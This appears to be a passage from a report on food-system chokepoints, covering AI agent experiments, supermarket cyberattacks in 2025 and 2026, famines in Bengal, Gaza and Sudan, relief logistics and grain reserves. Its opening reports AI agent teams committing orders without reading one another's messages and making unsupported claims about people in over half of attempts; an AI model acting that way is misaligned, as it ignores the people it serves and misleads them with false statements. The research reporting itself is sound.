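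*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments. AI agents were given tasks that involved sharing something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The experiments compared teams, in which each agent served a different person, with a single agent that served everyone. Teams did worse in all four settings. When the task was to share a computing budget, a single agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Teams using the same model achieved 30 percent, or 7 percent if they could not exchange messages.

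In one failure that resembles panic buying, agents placing a group food order or booking a trip often committed before reading one another's messages. The researchers reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams with a rule that blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. Agents honored the request they had previously ignored in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule. Claude teams also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their attempts, which would be dangerous if the claims were about grain stocks.

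The scores do not carry over to grain markets. The agents had no prices from which to judge scarcity and no trading partners they would need again next year. In the computing task, much of the loss was associated with agents doing nothing, whereas the governments of 2008 did too much. Paliskara and colleagues did not test human teams, so the results cannot show whether AI advisers would handle a rice shortage worse than officials did in 2008. A single agent could not serve every country, because no government would let it decide who gets the rice. The rule about reading messages would be easier to copy. A ministry could require its staff to check a reported ban and current stock figures with other governments before it bans exports or places an emergency order.

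## Food distribution software and the attacks of 2025 and 2026

A failure in the software used to supply supermarkets can empty shelves within days, whereas an export ban takes weeks or months to change what people eat. Attackers caused several of these software failures in North America and Europe between June 2025 and November 2026. Companies lost food and sales, but no widespread hunger followed.

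### How a supermarket fills its shelves

When a cashier scans a packet of pasta, software subtracts it from the shop's stock record. Once a day or more, the software decides how much to order, using a formula along these lines:

order = expected sales until the following delivery + safety stock − stock in the shop − stock on its way

If a shop expects to sell 160 packets, wants 40 spare, has 90 on the shelf and is waiting for another 50, it orders 60. The order goes to a regional warehouse. There, more software tells workers or robots where to find the goods, groups them by shop and assigns them to trucks. The warehouse uses the same records to order from its own suppliers.

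Pieter Zwaan of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, told the Associated Press (*French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing*, 2026) that Dutch supermarkets rely on several deliveries a day. He said shops could not order and receive goods that often without computers and electricity.

The amount of food in the system varies by product, country and season. The table gives rough estimates that assume normal rates of sale.

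| Food | In the shop | In the regional warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Bread, milk, fresh meat and vegetables | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Rice, pasta, flour, oil and tins | 3 days to 2 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Frozen food | 1 to 2 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |

If shoppers buy twice as much as usual, shop stocks last half as long. Most of the food that could keep a city going is in warehouses, where people can't get it unless someone sends it out.

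Warehouses struggle to send food out without their software. A worker can see that the racks are full but may not know which shop needs what, where a product is or which pallet expires first. Robots and conveyor belts may not run at all. Rodríguez García and Ponce (2025), in *Supply chains under (cyber) attack*, warn that a failed warehouse system can stop a whole supply chain, not just one building. In late 2024 an attack on Blue Yonder, a company whose cloud software many retailers use, forced the British supermarket chain Morrisons back to manual work in most of its UK warehouses. It also disrupted Starbucks shops in the United States. The attack is a small precedent for an error in an AI system that many companies share, because one supplier's failure affected unrelated companies on two continents.

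### Three weeks of disruption at UNFI

The wholesaler United Natural Foods (UNFI) supplies 30,000 shops and other customer sites in North America from 52 warehouses, and is the main distributor to Whole Foods. On 5 June 2025 it discovered a cyberattack and shut down its whole network, according to CyberScoop's *United Natural Foods loses up to $400M in sales after cyberattack* (2025). Grocery Dive reported that UNFI then served customers with manual processes. Some food spoiled, and some Whole Foods shops had empty shelves and freezers.

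UNFI restored electronic ordering on 16 June and its other core systems by 26 June. It estimated its lost sales at up to $400 million and the cost of manual workarounds at $20 million. CyberScoop links the attack to Scattered Spider, a criminal group that attacks companies for money.

UNFI's lost sales give a rough idea of how much food kept moving. The company normally sells about $600 million of goods a week, so it lost slightly more than a fifth of its sales over three weeks. Even if the entire loss fell in the ten days without electronic ordering, UNFI still made over half its usual sales for that period. Some of those sales were probably late orders that went out after the restart, so deliveries on the worst days may have been well below half the usual level. The lost sales were up to twenty times what UNFI spent on working manually, which suggests that it lacked trained people and usable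 records rather than money.

### Overheated refrigerators in France and its neighbors

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of French supermarkets. Some units reached 50 °C, and the heat lasted about six hours. Ruberry (2026) reported an initial count of at least 400 shops in *Cyberattack destroys food at hundreds of French grocery stores*. The authorities later raised the count to about 700 of the country's roughly 10,000 supermarkets.

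Some shops had to throw away all their perishable food, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). CERT-FR, the French government's cyber response team, reports in *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) that fires started in at least 15 cases. It lists several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some food factories among the victims.

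Estimates of the loss differ. The Intermarché chain alone reported losing "tens of millions of euros" in a day, while Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) cites a French news channel's estimate of several million euros overall. Intermarché may have counted lost sales and damaged equipment as well as food. Neither figure gives the weight of food lost. French households spend very roughly €500 million a day on food, so a loss of €50 million would be about a tenth of one day's shopping.

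Shops were restocking by 14 October, two days after the attack, although the French cybersecurity agency had warned the night before that attacks were probably still going on. In one Paris supermarket, a 4 a.m. alert saved most of the fresh fruit and vegetables, but the frozen food was already ruined.

A second wave hit grocery stores in at least nine other European countries on 2 November, but it reached far fewer shops than the first. Carrefour had trouble at 15 of its 700 Belgian stores and Coop at 7 of more than 800 in Sweden, according to ABC News' *European grocery chains' freezers, refrigerators targeted in apparent cyberattacks* (2026). All of Carrefour's Belgian stores stayed open because only a few refrigeration units had failed.

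Repairs could take much longer after a bigger attack if the same technicians had to fix many more units. A Belgian refrigeration company said the affected units needed physical modifications as well as new software (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). Its technicians had to fix about 20 of the hundreds of units it looks after.

On 9 November France's foreign minister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attack. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators had found traces of Farsi, internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, and similarities to earlier campaigns by one of the Guards' cyber units. Iran called the accusation "baseless and malicious" (Xinhua, *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack*, 2026). The minister did not directly accuse Iran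 of the attacks elsewhere.

### The outage at Ahold Delhaize

The Dutch supermarket group Ahold Delhaize had a different problem the same weekend. It owns Albert Heijn, the largest chain in the Netherlands, as well as Delhaize in Belgium and Food Lion and Stop & Shop in the United States. The Dutch cybersecurity center saw no reason to think the French and Dutch incidents were connected.

Ahold Delhaize detected suspicious activity and took systems offline to protect them, which affected most of its brands in Europe and the United States (Ahold Delhaize, 2026). Its investigation confirmed that attackers were responsible, but the company did not name them. The disruption reached warehouses, online orders and shelf prices. In *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium*, Martin (2026) noted that it was unclear how much of the disruption the precautions had caused. UNFI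 had also shut down its network, and a food company that suspected an AI system of sabotage might do the same.

The cyberattack on Ahold Delhaize temporarily paralyzed supply chains and left shelves empty in some shops, according to The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250 million in lost sales* (2026). All of the group's stores stayed open, and on 14 October an Albert Heijn store near The Hague had plenty of most products, although its tomato trays were empty. Albert Heijn's online ordering was out for eleven days, according to APA's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Supermarkt-Riesen Ahold Millionen* (2026). Ahold Delhaize expects to lose €200 million to €250 million in sales, roughly what it sells in one normal day.

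### Is there any evidence that AI was involved?

There is no known evidence that AI caused or assisted any of these incidents. After the November attacks, a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity agency said the agency was worried about a rise in incidents, "partly due to the targeted use of AI", but did not yet know whether the attackers had used it, Martin reported.

The French attack would not have needed AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports that France's cybersecurity agency ruled out a sophisticated attack. The attackers may still have used AI, since people use it for easy work too.

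None of the incidents involved a mistake by a retailer's own AI. They show what happens when distribution software stops, so they are useful for judging the effects of an AI outage. They are much less useful for judging what would happen if an AI system kept running but sent food to the wrong places, because UNFI and Ahold Delhaize knew within a day or so that something was wrong.

### Why shoppers did not go hungry

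Most shoppers could buy food elsewhere. About 93 percent of French supermarkets were unaffected by the October attack, and Dutch shoppers who couldn't find a product at Albert Heijn could try another chain. The affected shops also kept selling much of their range. Heat ruins milk and frozen fish but not rice, pasta or tinned food, so even a shop that lost every chilled product still had days of food on its shelves.

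Repairs were quick enough that the attacks could have caused hunger only if deliveries had stopped completely. French shops were restocking in two days, and UNFI's customers were ordering electronically again in under two weeks.

Most people in these countries could also afford to buy a more expensive brand or drive to a shop farther away, because they spend a fairly small part of their income on food. People who depend on home delivery had fewer choices. Martin quotes a housebound Stop & Shop customer who could not find out whether a grocery order would arrive. No agency appears to have counted people in that position, and a few may well have missed meals.

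### If most distributors stopped for a month

If a shared fault disabled the software of most food distributors in a rich country for a month, while electricity, fuel and phones kept working, the first protection to fail would be the option of shopping elsewhere. Rival supermarkets would have the same problem, and independent grocers depend on wholesalers such as UNFI. Any chain that still worked would face demand for several times the food it normally sells.

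The assumption that recovery would take a month is not absurd. UNFI needed three weeks to recover even though it could call on outside security specialists. If fifty distributors needed the same specialists in the same week, most would have to wait.

Being able to pay would help some people at first, but it would not help the country as a whole. In the first days, wealthier households would buy what was left in the shops, and people waiting for their wages might find nothing. After that, even wealthier households could not buy food that was stuck in warehouses.

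The outcome would therefore depend on how much food distributors could send out by hand. The table is based on the assumption that homes and shops together hold enough food for ten normal days. The last column shows what people would eat if everyone rationed and shared equally from the first day.

| Share of normal deliveries that continues | When homes and shops run out if people eat as usual | Food available after that | Average over 30 days with rationing |
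|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Not within the month | | 100% |
| 50% | Day 20 | 50% of normal | 83% |
| 20% | Day 12 | 20% of normal | 53% |
| None | Day 10 | None | 33% |

On these assumptions, distributors could keep people at the IPC's minimum, about 70 percent of normal, by making 37 percent of their usual deliveries. UNFI delivered a larger share than that on average, but its electronic ordering was back for about half of the three-week disruption, and its customers could turn to other wholesalers. The first days of June 2025 would be a better guide, but UNFI has not published its deliveries for them.

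To provide 2,100 kilocalories per person, a city of a million people would need about 580 tonnes of flour or rice a day, or about 23 trucks carrying 25 tonnes each. People with paper lists could organize these deliveries if they stopped trying to send shops thousands of different products. They would still have to find enough flour and rice, and residents would also need some protein and vitamins. Babies who depend on formula would need it from the start.

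A month-long disruption in which at least a third of deliveries continued would probably cause fear, weight loss and serious hunger among people with little food at home, but not famine. If almost all deliveries stopped for a month, most healthy adults would survive on stored food and body fat, but infants, sick people and the very old would start dying before the month ended. None of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 came close to stopping deliveries on that scale. To do so, a software fault would also have to prevent most distributors from working manually.

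### Who depends least on the software

People who rarely use supermarkets would feel such a failure least. A family in rural Malawi that eats its own maize would notice little at first. In many African and South Asian cities, people buy much of their food in street markets from traders who order by phone and take cash. This is an inference from how people shop, because there seem to be no good comparative measurements of dependence on distribution software.

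Food supplies in low-income areas can also depend on software. India's ration shops serve about 800 million people, and most of the shops use electronic devices to check who is entitled to grain. If those devices failed, officials would have to let shopkeepers hand out grain from paper lists. Street markets also sell imported rice and flour that has passed through ports and mills, so a long failure at those sites would affect the markets some weeks later.

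Many of the people who could best withstand a software outage are vulnerable to a fertilizer shortage or a jump in the wheat price. A French household, by contrast, can outbid most of the world for grain, but may have only a week's food in the kitchen if the trucks stop.

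## Famines in which food existed but could not be reached

About 2 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 and 1944, although one influential estimate puts the province's food supply only 5 percent below normal. In Gaza in 2025, people starved while thousands of tonnes of food sat just outside the border. Survival in such places depends on someone getting food past whatever blocks it, so relief is itself a chokepoint.

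### Bengal in 1943

Bengal was a province of British India with 60 million people. Japan's conquest of neighboring Burma in 1942 ended rice imports from there and made officials fear an invasion. To deprive a Japanese army of food and transport, officials removed rice from coastal districts and confiscated or destroyed boats that could carry more than ten people. They took about 40,000 tonnes of rice, less than 1 percent of what Bengal ate in a year. The loss of boats probably did more harm, because officials took around two thirds of the registered boats and traders and fishermen in the river delta had few other ways to travel.

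A cyclone and a plant disease then damaged the winter rice crop. The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943. Farm wages rose much less, and a laborer whose pay stayed the same could buy little more than a third as much rice in August as in December. Most factory workers and civil servants in Calcutta survived because their employers or the government sold them cheap rice, while landless laborers and fishermen died in large numbers.

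Estimates of the death toll range from 800,000 to 3.8 million, and 2.1 million is a common middle figure. Many victims died of malaria or other diseases that hunger had made more dangerous.

In Bengal in 1943, the government never declared a famine, and other Indian provinces kept their grain at home. On 22 August The Statesman, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of starving people, which made headlines abroad and pushed the government to act. The army began moving relief food that autumn.

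Amartya Sen used Bengal as a leading example of lost entitlement. He calculated that the food supply in 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. He argued that war spending and panic buying had raised prices beyond what rural workers could pay. An official inquiry had earlier estimated a shortage of about three weeks' supply, or 6 percent.

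Critics such as the historian Mark Tauger reply that the crop statistics were unreliable and that plant disease did far more damage than Sen allowed. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda points out that officials who searched for hoarded rice in 1943 found little, which is good evidence that the shortage was larger than Sen thought. But a larger shortage doesn't explain why Calcutta's factory workers lived while laborers outside the city died. On either account, cheap or free food from outside Bengal would have saved many of the victims, and Britain's war cabinet sent much less than officials in India asked for.

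### Famine findings in Gaza and Sudan

The IPC has found famine in Gaza and Sudan several times since 2024. The last two columns cover all of each territory, not only the areas in famine.

| Date | Territory | Areas in famine | People in Phase 3 or worse | People in Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Sudan | Zamzam camp | 25.6 million | 755,000 |
| December 2024 | Sudan | Five areas | 24.6 million | 638,000 |
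| August 2025 | Gaza | Gaza Governorate | Nearly 2 million | Over 500,000 |
| November 2025 | Sudan | El Fasher and Kadugli | 21.2 million | 375,000 |
| December 2025 | Gaza | None | 1.6 million | Over 100,000 |
| May 2026 | Sudan | None, but 14 at risk | 19.5 million | 135,000 |
| July 2026 | Gaza | None | 1.2 million | None |

### What blocked food and money in Gaza

Israel, which controls the crossings into Gaza, let in no food between 2 March and 19 May 2025 and too little in the following two months, according to IPC's *Famine Review Committee* (2025). Gaza needs about 62,000 tonnes of basic food a month, and its own farms could supply little of it because only 1.5 percent of the cropland was both undamaged and accessible. By mid-July stocks had run out, and food from all sources provided about 1,394 kilocalories per person a day.

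The committee concluded that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was in famine between 1 July and 15 August. Famine therefore came four to five months after the complete cutoff, and serious hunger began earlier. A population that had not already lived through 17 months of war would probably have held out longer.

Food that crossed the border into Gaza often got no further. Between mid-March and mid-July, aid agencies requested 1,445 missions that needed Israeli coordination, and Israel facilitated 35 percent of them. Hungry crowds or armed groups intercepted much of the UN's food on the way. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organization with American and Israeli backing, handed out food from a few sites that opened for an average of 23 minutes a day. Some people had to walk six hours round trip, and many died trying to collect food.

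Money was also hard to get. Nearly 80 percent of households had no income, and fees on electronic transfers, including money sent by relatives abroad, reached 45 to 50 percent. Most small traders accepted only cash, and internet or service outages disrupted digital wallets for more than a fifth of the vendors who had active accounts.

Israel rejected the famine finding and accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 percent and of lacking proof that enough people had died. The IPC replied that 15 percent was its existing threshold for surveys that measure children's arms, while 30 percent applied to weight and height. The objection about deaths is stronger, because the IPC's own analysts could not reach a conclusion on mortality. The committee decided instead, and it called the evidence "reasonable" rather than "solid". The evidence on food was much clearer. In July,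 36 percent of survey respondents in Gaza Governorate reported very severe hunger, well above the 20 percent threshold.

### What relief changed in Gaza

A ceasefire in October 2025 let agencies bring in far more aid, and by December the IPC had found that Gaza was no longer in famine, according to Common Dreams' *Palestinian toddler fights severe malnutrition amid blockade in Gaza* (2026). Food parcels reached 2.13 million people in November. IPC's *Humanitarian assistance drives food security and nutrition gains* (2026) reported that admissions of malnourished children for treatment fell from nearly 17,000 in August 2025 to nearly 2,900 in March 2026, and that by June 2026 fewer than 5 percent of children were acutely malnourished. The decline took about as long as the famine had taken to develop.

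The improvement depends on aid continuing. By May 2026 food parcels were reaching only 1.49 million people, and 83 percent of households had no source of income. The IPC projected that 1.4 million people, 67 percent of the population, would be in Phase 3 or worse between July and December, and estimated that the number would be 1.9 million without food aid.

Halabi (2026) reports in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* that COGAT, the Israeli military body that manages the crossings, called these findings biased and said the IPC had ignored its data. COGAT said that 1.8 million tons of food had entered Gaza since the ceasefire, three times what it says the UN considers necessary, and that market prices had fallen 72 percent. It also accused Hamas of seizing aid.

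COGAT's total is about 3 kilograms per person a day. If that is right, Gaza as a whole had plenty of food, but this would not disprove the IPC's findings, which concern what households eat. Lower prices do little for a family with no money. The aid group Mercy Corps similarly warned in its *Statement on Release of Latest IPC Hunger Report in Gaza* (2026) that available food doesn't protect people who cannot afford it.

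### Sudan's besieged towns

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023. The RSF besieged El Fasher, in Darfur, for over a year and captured it in October 2025. According to Food Security Portal, households there went days without food while the markets barely functioned, and people in besieged Kadugli foraged. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) possibly persists in besieged Kadugli and Dilling* (2025) reported that in October the World Food Programme delivered food to Kadugli and nearby Dilling for the first time in over a year.

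Hunger eased elsewhere in Sudan over the same period. The number of people in Phase 3 or worse fell by 3.4 million, which IPC (2025) attributed largely to less fighting and better aid access in Khartoum and two other states. Darfur and Kordofan, where the fighting continued, had 98 percent of the people in Phase 5.

By February 2026 Sudan no longer met the famine thresholds, according to FEWS NET's *Famine thresholds no longer met, but credible risk of Famine persists* (2026). Relief was only partly responsible. Conditions in El Fasher and Kadugli had improved largely because starving people had left for places with more food, according to the IPC's *Major food and nutrition crisis persists as conflict enters fourth year* (2026).

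Conditions in Sudan were worsening again at the end of 2026. Drought had spread across more than half of the country by October, according to IPC's *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026). Surveys of two camps in South Darfur found acute malnutrition rates of 38 and 30.8 percent among children (allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine*, 2026). WFP (2026) reported that an aerial attack on 3 October hit two trucks carrying its food in South Kordofan.

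Sudan's army-backed government disputes the famine findings. In December 2024 it withdrew from the IPC system, accusing it of publishing unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty. The IPC acknowledges gaps in its data, but the worst are in places surveyors cannot reach, where the IPC expects it is undercounting hunger. The Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese civilian coalition, blames the famine on the war, restrictions on aid, displacement and lost livelihoods, according to allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026).

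### The World Food Programme as a chokepoint

WFP's plans cover 103 million people in 2026 and 91 million in 2027. No other relief agency could quickly take over work on that scale. A sack of WFP grain usually reaches a family in four steps:

1. Donors, mostly governments, promise money. WFP has no guaranteed income.
2. Its buyers order grain, beans and oil, from farmers near the crisis if they can and from world markets if they cannot.
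3. Ships, trains and trucks carry the food to WFP's warehouses.
4. Trucking companies take it to distribution points, where staff or local charities check names against a list and hand it out.

The whole process can take about four months. WFP shortens this by buying some food before donors have paid and storing it near likely crises. Where markets work, it often sends cash instead, which avoids shipping and lets families choose what to buy. In Lebanon, a cash program that WFP helped build can reach some households within four days of a crisis, according to allAfrica's *4 Things to Know About WFP's 2027 Global Outlook* (2026). Cash achieves little in a besieged town with no food for sale.

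Funding is a chokepoint too. The United States gave nearly half of WFP's funds in 2024 and then cut its foreign aid. WFP's income fell from $9.8 billion in 2024 to roughly $6.4 billion in 2025. It is seeking $12.15 billion for 2027, or about $134 for each person it plans to help. At that rate, $6.4 billion would help only 48 million people.

WFP responds to the loss by cutting rations as well as the number of people it feeds. Displaced families in the Sudanese city of El Obeid were sharing already reduced rations with neighbors who had none, WFP's country director said in allAfrica's *Hunger Deepens for Displaced Families in Sudan's El Obeid* (2026). In November, food deliveries to a camp in northern Sudan stopped. WFP then agreed to supply 30,000 people there for one month, according to allAfrica's *UN WFP Pledges Month-Long Food Aid for 30,000 Displaced* (2026). "Inevitably, that means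 we're leaving people behind," WFP's Matthew Hollingworth said of such choices in Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026).

People who depend entirely on rations can go hungry within weeks of a missed delivery. If the delivery was missed because of a lack of money, restoring the supply can take months, because WFP may have to order the food again.

### Missing famine warnings

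Relief agencies need to know about a famine months before it begins. FEWS NET, a famine warning system funded by the United States, went offline in January 2025 when the US government froze foreign aid, and was largely unavailable for about five months.

War also leaves gaps in the data. For its May 2026 report, the IPC could make forecasts for only 56 of 195 areas in Sudan. It lacked adequate data on El Obeid, where more than 100,000 displaced people were sheltering by July.

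Missing data can also make hunger appear to fall. In November 2025 the IPC forecast slightly fewer hungry people in Sudan for early 2026 than for the preceding months. It warned that the number fell mainly because it could not classify areas with about 841,000 people, including El Fasher and Kadugli. An AI system that allocated food by the totals alone could have moved supplies away from some of the country's hungriest people.

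### Where relief uses software and AI

Relief agencies publish little about how much they rely on AI. People still make most of the decisions that matter. For example, twenty-five experts prepared the IPC's May 2026 report on Sudan. Centralized software is more common than AI, especially for recording who should get aid and paying them. The effects of failure listed in the table are inferences.

| Task | How agencies do it | If the system stops | If its output is wrong |
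|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing recipients | Surveys, local committees and statistical scores, with machine learning in a few programs | Staff can use the last list, which misses new arrivals | Hungry families get nothing |
| Checking identity | Cards, fingerprints and iris scans linked to a database | Long queues, then paper lists | Real recipients lose their rations |
| Paying cash | Banks, mobile phones and electronic vouchers | Families may be unable to buy food within days | Money goes to the wrong people |
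| Forecasting hunger | Human analysts, weather models and machine learning estimates where surveys are missing | Warnings come late | Aid goes to the wrong district, or not at all |

During the pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used machine learning on mobile phone records to find poor people and send them cash. The researchers involved found that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by district. It could still miss people without phones, who are often among the poorest.

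Identity checks have already played a part in stopping relief. In 2019 WFP suspended food aid to 850,000 people in Sanaa, Yemen's capital, for about two months, partly because the Houthi authorities were resisting the fingerprint registration WFP wanted in order to prevent theft. In 2023 WFP stopped food aid throughout Ethiopia for months after discovering widespread theft, and resumed it with tighter controls on recipient lists.

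No computer failure caused either stoppage. But an agency can halt deliveries when it no longer trusts that food is reaching the right people, so an AI error that corrupted recipient lists could have the same result, even with full warehouses and working trucks. If many agencies used the same database, they might all stop at once.

Food is easier than cash to distribute without computers. In a camp, staff can keep lists on paper, or give every family the same ration and accept that some will collect twice. In most camps, a week-long software failure would therefore cause less hunger than the funding cuts already have. Staff cannot easily replace millions of phone payments with banknotes, particularly in a war.

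Forecasts automatically trigger only a small part of relief. WFP arranges some payments in advance and releases them when a forecast of drought or flood passes an agreed threshold. In 2026 these arrangements covered 5.7 million people, about one for every 18 people WFP planned to help. A faulty forecast could leave some of them without early help, but WFP could still send ordinary aid later if it had the money.

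### Why a small shortage can kill many people

When food is short, richer people pay more and eat as before, so the loss falls on people who can't afford the higher prices. If everyone shared a 2 percent loss of the world's food equally, each person would eat about 60 kilocalories less a day and hardly notice.

| Share of the world's people who bear the loss | Loss per person per day |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 kcal |
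| One in four | 240 kcal |
| One in ten | 600 kcal |
| One in twenty | 1,210 kcal |

In the last case, about 400 million people would lose more than half of the 2,100 kilocalories they need a day. A real shortage would not be confined so exactly to one group, because many poor people grow some of their own food and governments protect others. But it would be concentrated much as it was in Bengal, where high rice prices did little harm to people with subsidized rations.

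High prices also reduce relief just as more people need it. Suppose that food and transport make up 60 percent of WFP's costs and their prices rise by 30 percent. The cost per person rises by 18 percent, and a budget that fed 103 million people feeds only 87 million. The other 16 million could lose their rations even though the world still had 98 percent of its food.

The amount of food needed to prevent this is small. A third of 1 percent of the world's cereal harvest could feed 45 million people for a year, and about 39 million were in Phase 4 or worse in the latest global count. Buying that much is possible even in a bad year, but delivering it requires money, working transport and permission to enter. WFP's chief, Luke Lindberg, said in Sudan that the agency can't "outfeed conflict" (WFP's *In war-torn Sudan, mothers worry about empty plates and lost childhoods*, 2026). An AI-driven disruption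 could therefore cause a famine without a large world shortage if it raised prices or halted relief where war had already left people with no other food.

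## The buffers and how long they last

The world stores enough grain to last about four months at current use, and it feeds more than that to animals each year. Together, these could feed people through a very bad harvest. But neither would help a city if its delivery trucks stopped, and both are concentrated in a few places. About half the stored grain is in China, and more than half the feed grain goes to animals in China, the United States and the European Union.

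### Stored grain

FAO expects the world to have 979.9 million tonnes of cereals left at the end of the 2026/27 season, 20 million more than at the start, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's report *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026). It expects people, animals and industry to use 2,974 million tonnes over the season, so the stocks equal 120 days of use. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) from November gave a slightly lower stocks-to-use ratio of 32.4 percent, or 118 days. People eat less than half of the world's grain directly, so the same stocks would cover what they eat for almost nine months if nobody fed any to animals.

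These figures count the grain each country has left just before its new harvest. If ports closed just after a harvest, a country would have far more in store, usually over 120 days of grain. For a failed harvest, the pre-harvest figure is the right one, because people already need the rest of the stored grain to get through the year.

*WASDE* (2026), the May edition of the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) monthly crop estimates, gives a total of only 777 million tonnes. The gap of about 200 million tonnes equals 25 days of world use. China doesn't publish its stocks, so both agencies estimate them. USDA estimates that China holds 396 million tonnes, or 51 percent of the world total. That would last China 224 days at its usual rate of use, while the rest of the world has enough for 60 days.

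| Country or region | Grain | Stocks in days of its own use |
|---|---|---|
| China | Wheat | 298 |
| India | Rice | 143 |
| North Africa | Wheat | 91 |
| Bangladesh | Wheat | 70 |
| Philippines | Rice | 61 |
| Nigeria | Wheat | 28 |

China's grain stocks help other countries indirectly, because China doesn't need to outbid them for imports when its silos are full. But it has no duty to sell them grain. Rice stocks are even more concentrated than those of other cereals, with China and India together holding 82 percent of the world's total.

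The world total also includes wheat that the Black Sea blockade has stranded in Russia and Ukraine. In May, before the blockade, USDA expected the two countries to end the season with 17 million tonnes. By November it expected 27 million (Good, 2026, *USDA Cuts Black Sea Wheat Exports as Global Trade Slows*).

Soybeans are a useful reserve of protein because they contain more of it than grain does. The October edition of USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) projects soybean stocks of 124.3 million tonnes. If people cooked these beans instead of crushing them for oil and animal feed, the stocks would provide about 2.4 billion people with 50 grams of protein a day for a year.

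### Reserves at home and in national stores

Food at home is the only buffer that needs no transport, so it matters most when distribution software fails and shops have only days of stock. A person can live for ten days on about 6 kilograms of rice or flour, and for a month on 18 kilograms, with water and fuel to cook it. The German government advises households to keep up to ten days of food. Families who spend half their income on food can rarely afford this, although farming families often store much of their own harvest.

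Some governments also keep national reserves or require companies to hold them. Switzerland makes importers store several months' supply of staples such as rice, sugar and cooking oil. A national reserve can fill the gap when imports stop, but the food takes days or weeks to reach people because someone has to mill the grain and deliver the flour.

### Grain for animals and fuel

Farmers feed animals about 1,090 million tonnes of cereals a year. This total combines FAO's 2025/26 figure of 927 million tonnes of coarse grains, mainly maize and barley, with USDA's figure of 161 million tonnes of wheat.

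Animals turn only about an eighth of the energy in their feed into meat, milk and eggs, so people would gain a lot of food by eating the grain themselves. Chicken farmers could shrink their flocks within weeks by not replacing the birds they slaughter, but cattle and pig farmers would need longer. Slaughtering more animals would also provide extra meat for a while, if people could chill, dry or salt it.

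Animal feed diverted to people would be a difficult diet. Most of it is maize, and people who live mainly on maize can develop pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, unless they treat the grain with lime or eat other foods with it. Mills in wheat-eating and rice-eating countries would also have to adapt to process maize.

American ethanol plants use about 142 million tonnes of maize a year, or 35 percent of the country's 2026 crop. This maize contains enough energy to feed about 680 million people for a year. The US government could free much of it quickly by suspending the rule that makes fuel companies blend ethanol into gasoline, though plants might keep buying maize if gasoline were expensive. American biofuel producers also use about 8 million tonnes of soybean oil, which has enough energy for another 93 million people.

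### How long the buffers would last after a very bad harvest

Suppose that harvests fall by 35 to 48 percent, the range modelled for wheat, maize and rice once stored inputs run out after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. The calculation assumes that:

- The world normally harvests 3,000 million tonnes of cereals a year and uses 2,974 million, and all cereals shrink by the same percentage.
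- Stocks stand at 980 million tonnes when the first bad harvest comes in.
- Farmers give up half of their feed grain, or 545 million tonnes a year. People need an eighth of that to replace the energy in the meat, milk and eggs they lose, which leaves a saving of 477 million tonnes.
- American ethanol plants stop. This saves 95 million tonnes, because farmers need the other third of the maize to replace feed that the plants used to supply as a by-product.
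- People eat as much as before, and the amounts that go to seed, beer, starch, other countries' biofuels and waste don't change.
- Trucks, ships and mills keep working, and the grain goes wherever people need it.

With a 48 percent loss, the harvest is 1,560 million tonnes, which is 1,414 million less than the world normally uses. Diverted feed and ethanol grain cover 572 million tonnes of this. The other 842 million has to come out of storage each year:

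980 ÷ 842 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months

If people can reach only half the stocks, the grain lasts 7 months.

| Grain diverted to people | Stocks within reach | 35% loss | 48% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 11 months | 8 months |
| None | Half | 6 months | 4 months |
| Half of feed, and US ethanol | All | 26 months | 14 months |
| Half of feed, and US ethanol | Half | 13 months | 7 months |
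| All feed, and US ethanol | All | No shortfall | 32 months |
| All feed, and US ethanol | Half | No shortfall | 16 months |

The rows with half the stocks roughly show what would happen if China kept its grain. On USDA's figures, if the world outside China diverted nothing, its stocks would last about 6 months after a 35 percent loss and 4 months after a 48 percent loss, as in the second row.

Diversion is a bigger buffer than storage in a long crisis because people can repeat it after every harvest, whereas they can eat the stocks only once. It also helps more if it starts early. If fertilizer plants stopped and governments diverted half the feed and all the American ethanol maize six months before the first bad harvest, they would add 286 million tonnes to the stocks. After a 48 percent loss, that would make the food last another four months. A three-month delay after the harvest would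 shorten the supply by two months.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, since it would not hold after a worldwide loss of electricity. The table better describes a long failure of fertilizer production that left transport and power intact, although a harvest loss of 35 to 48 percent would be less likely in that case.

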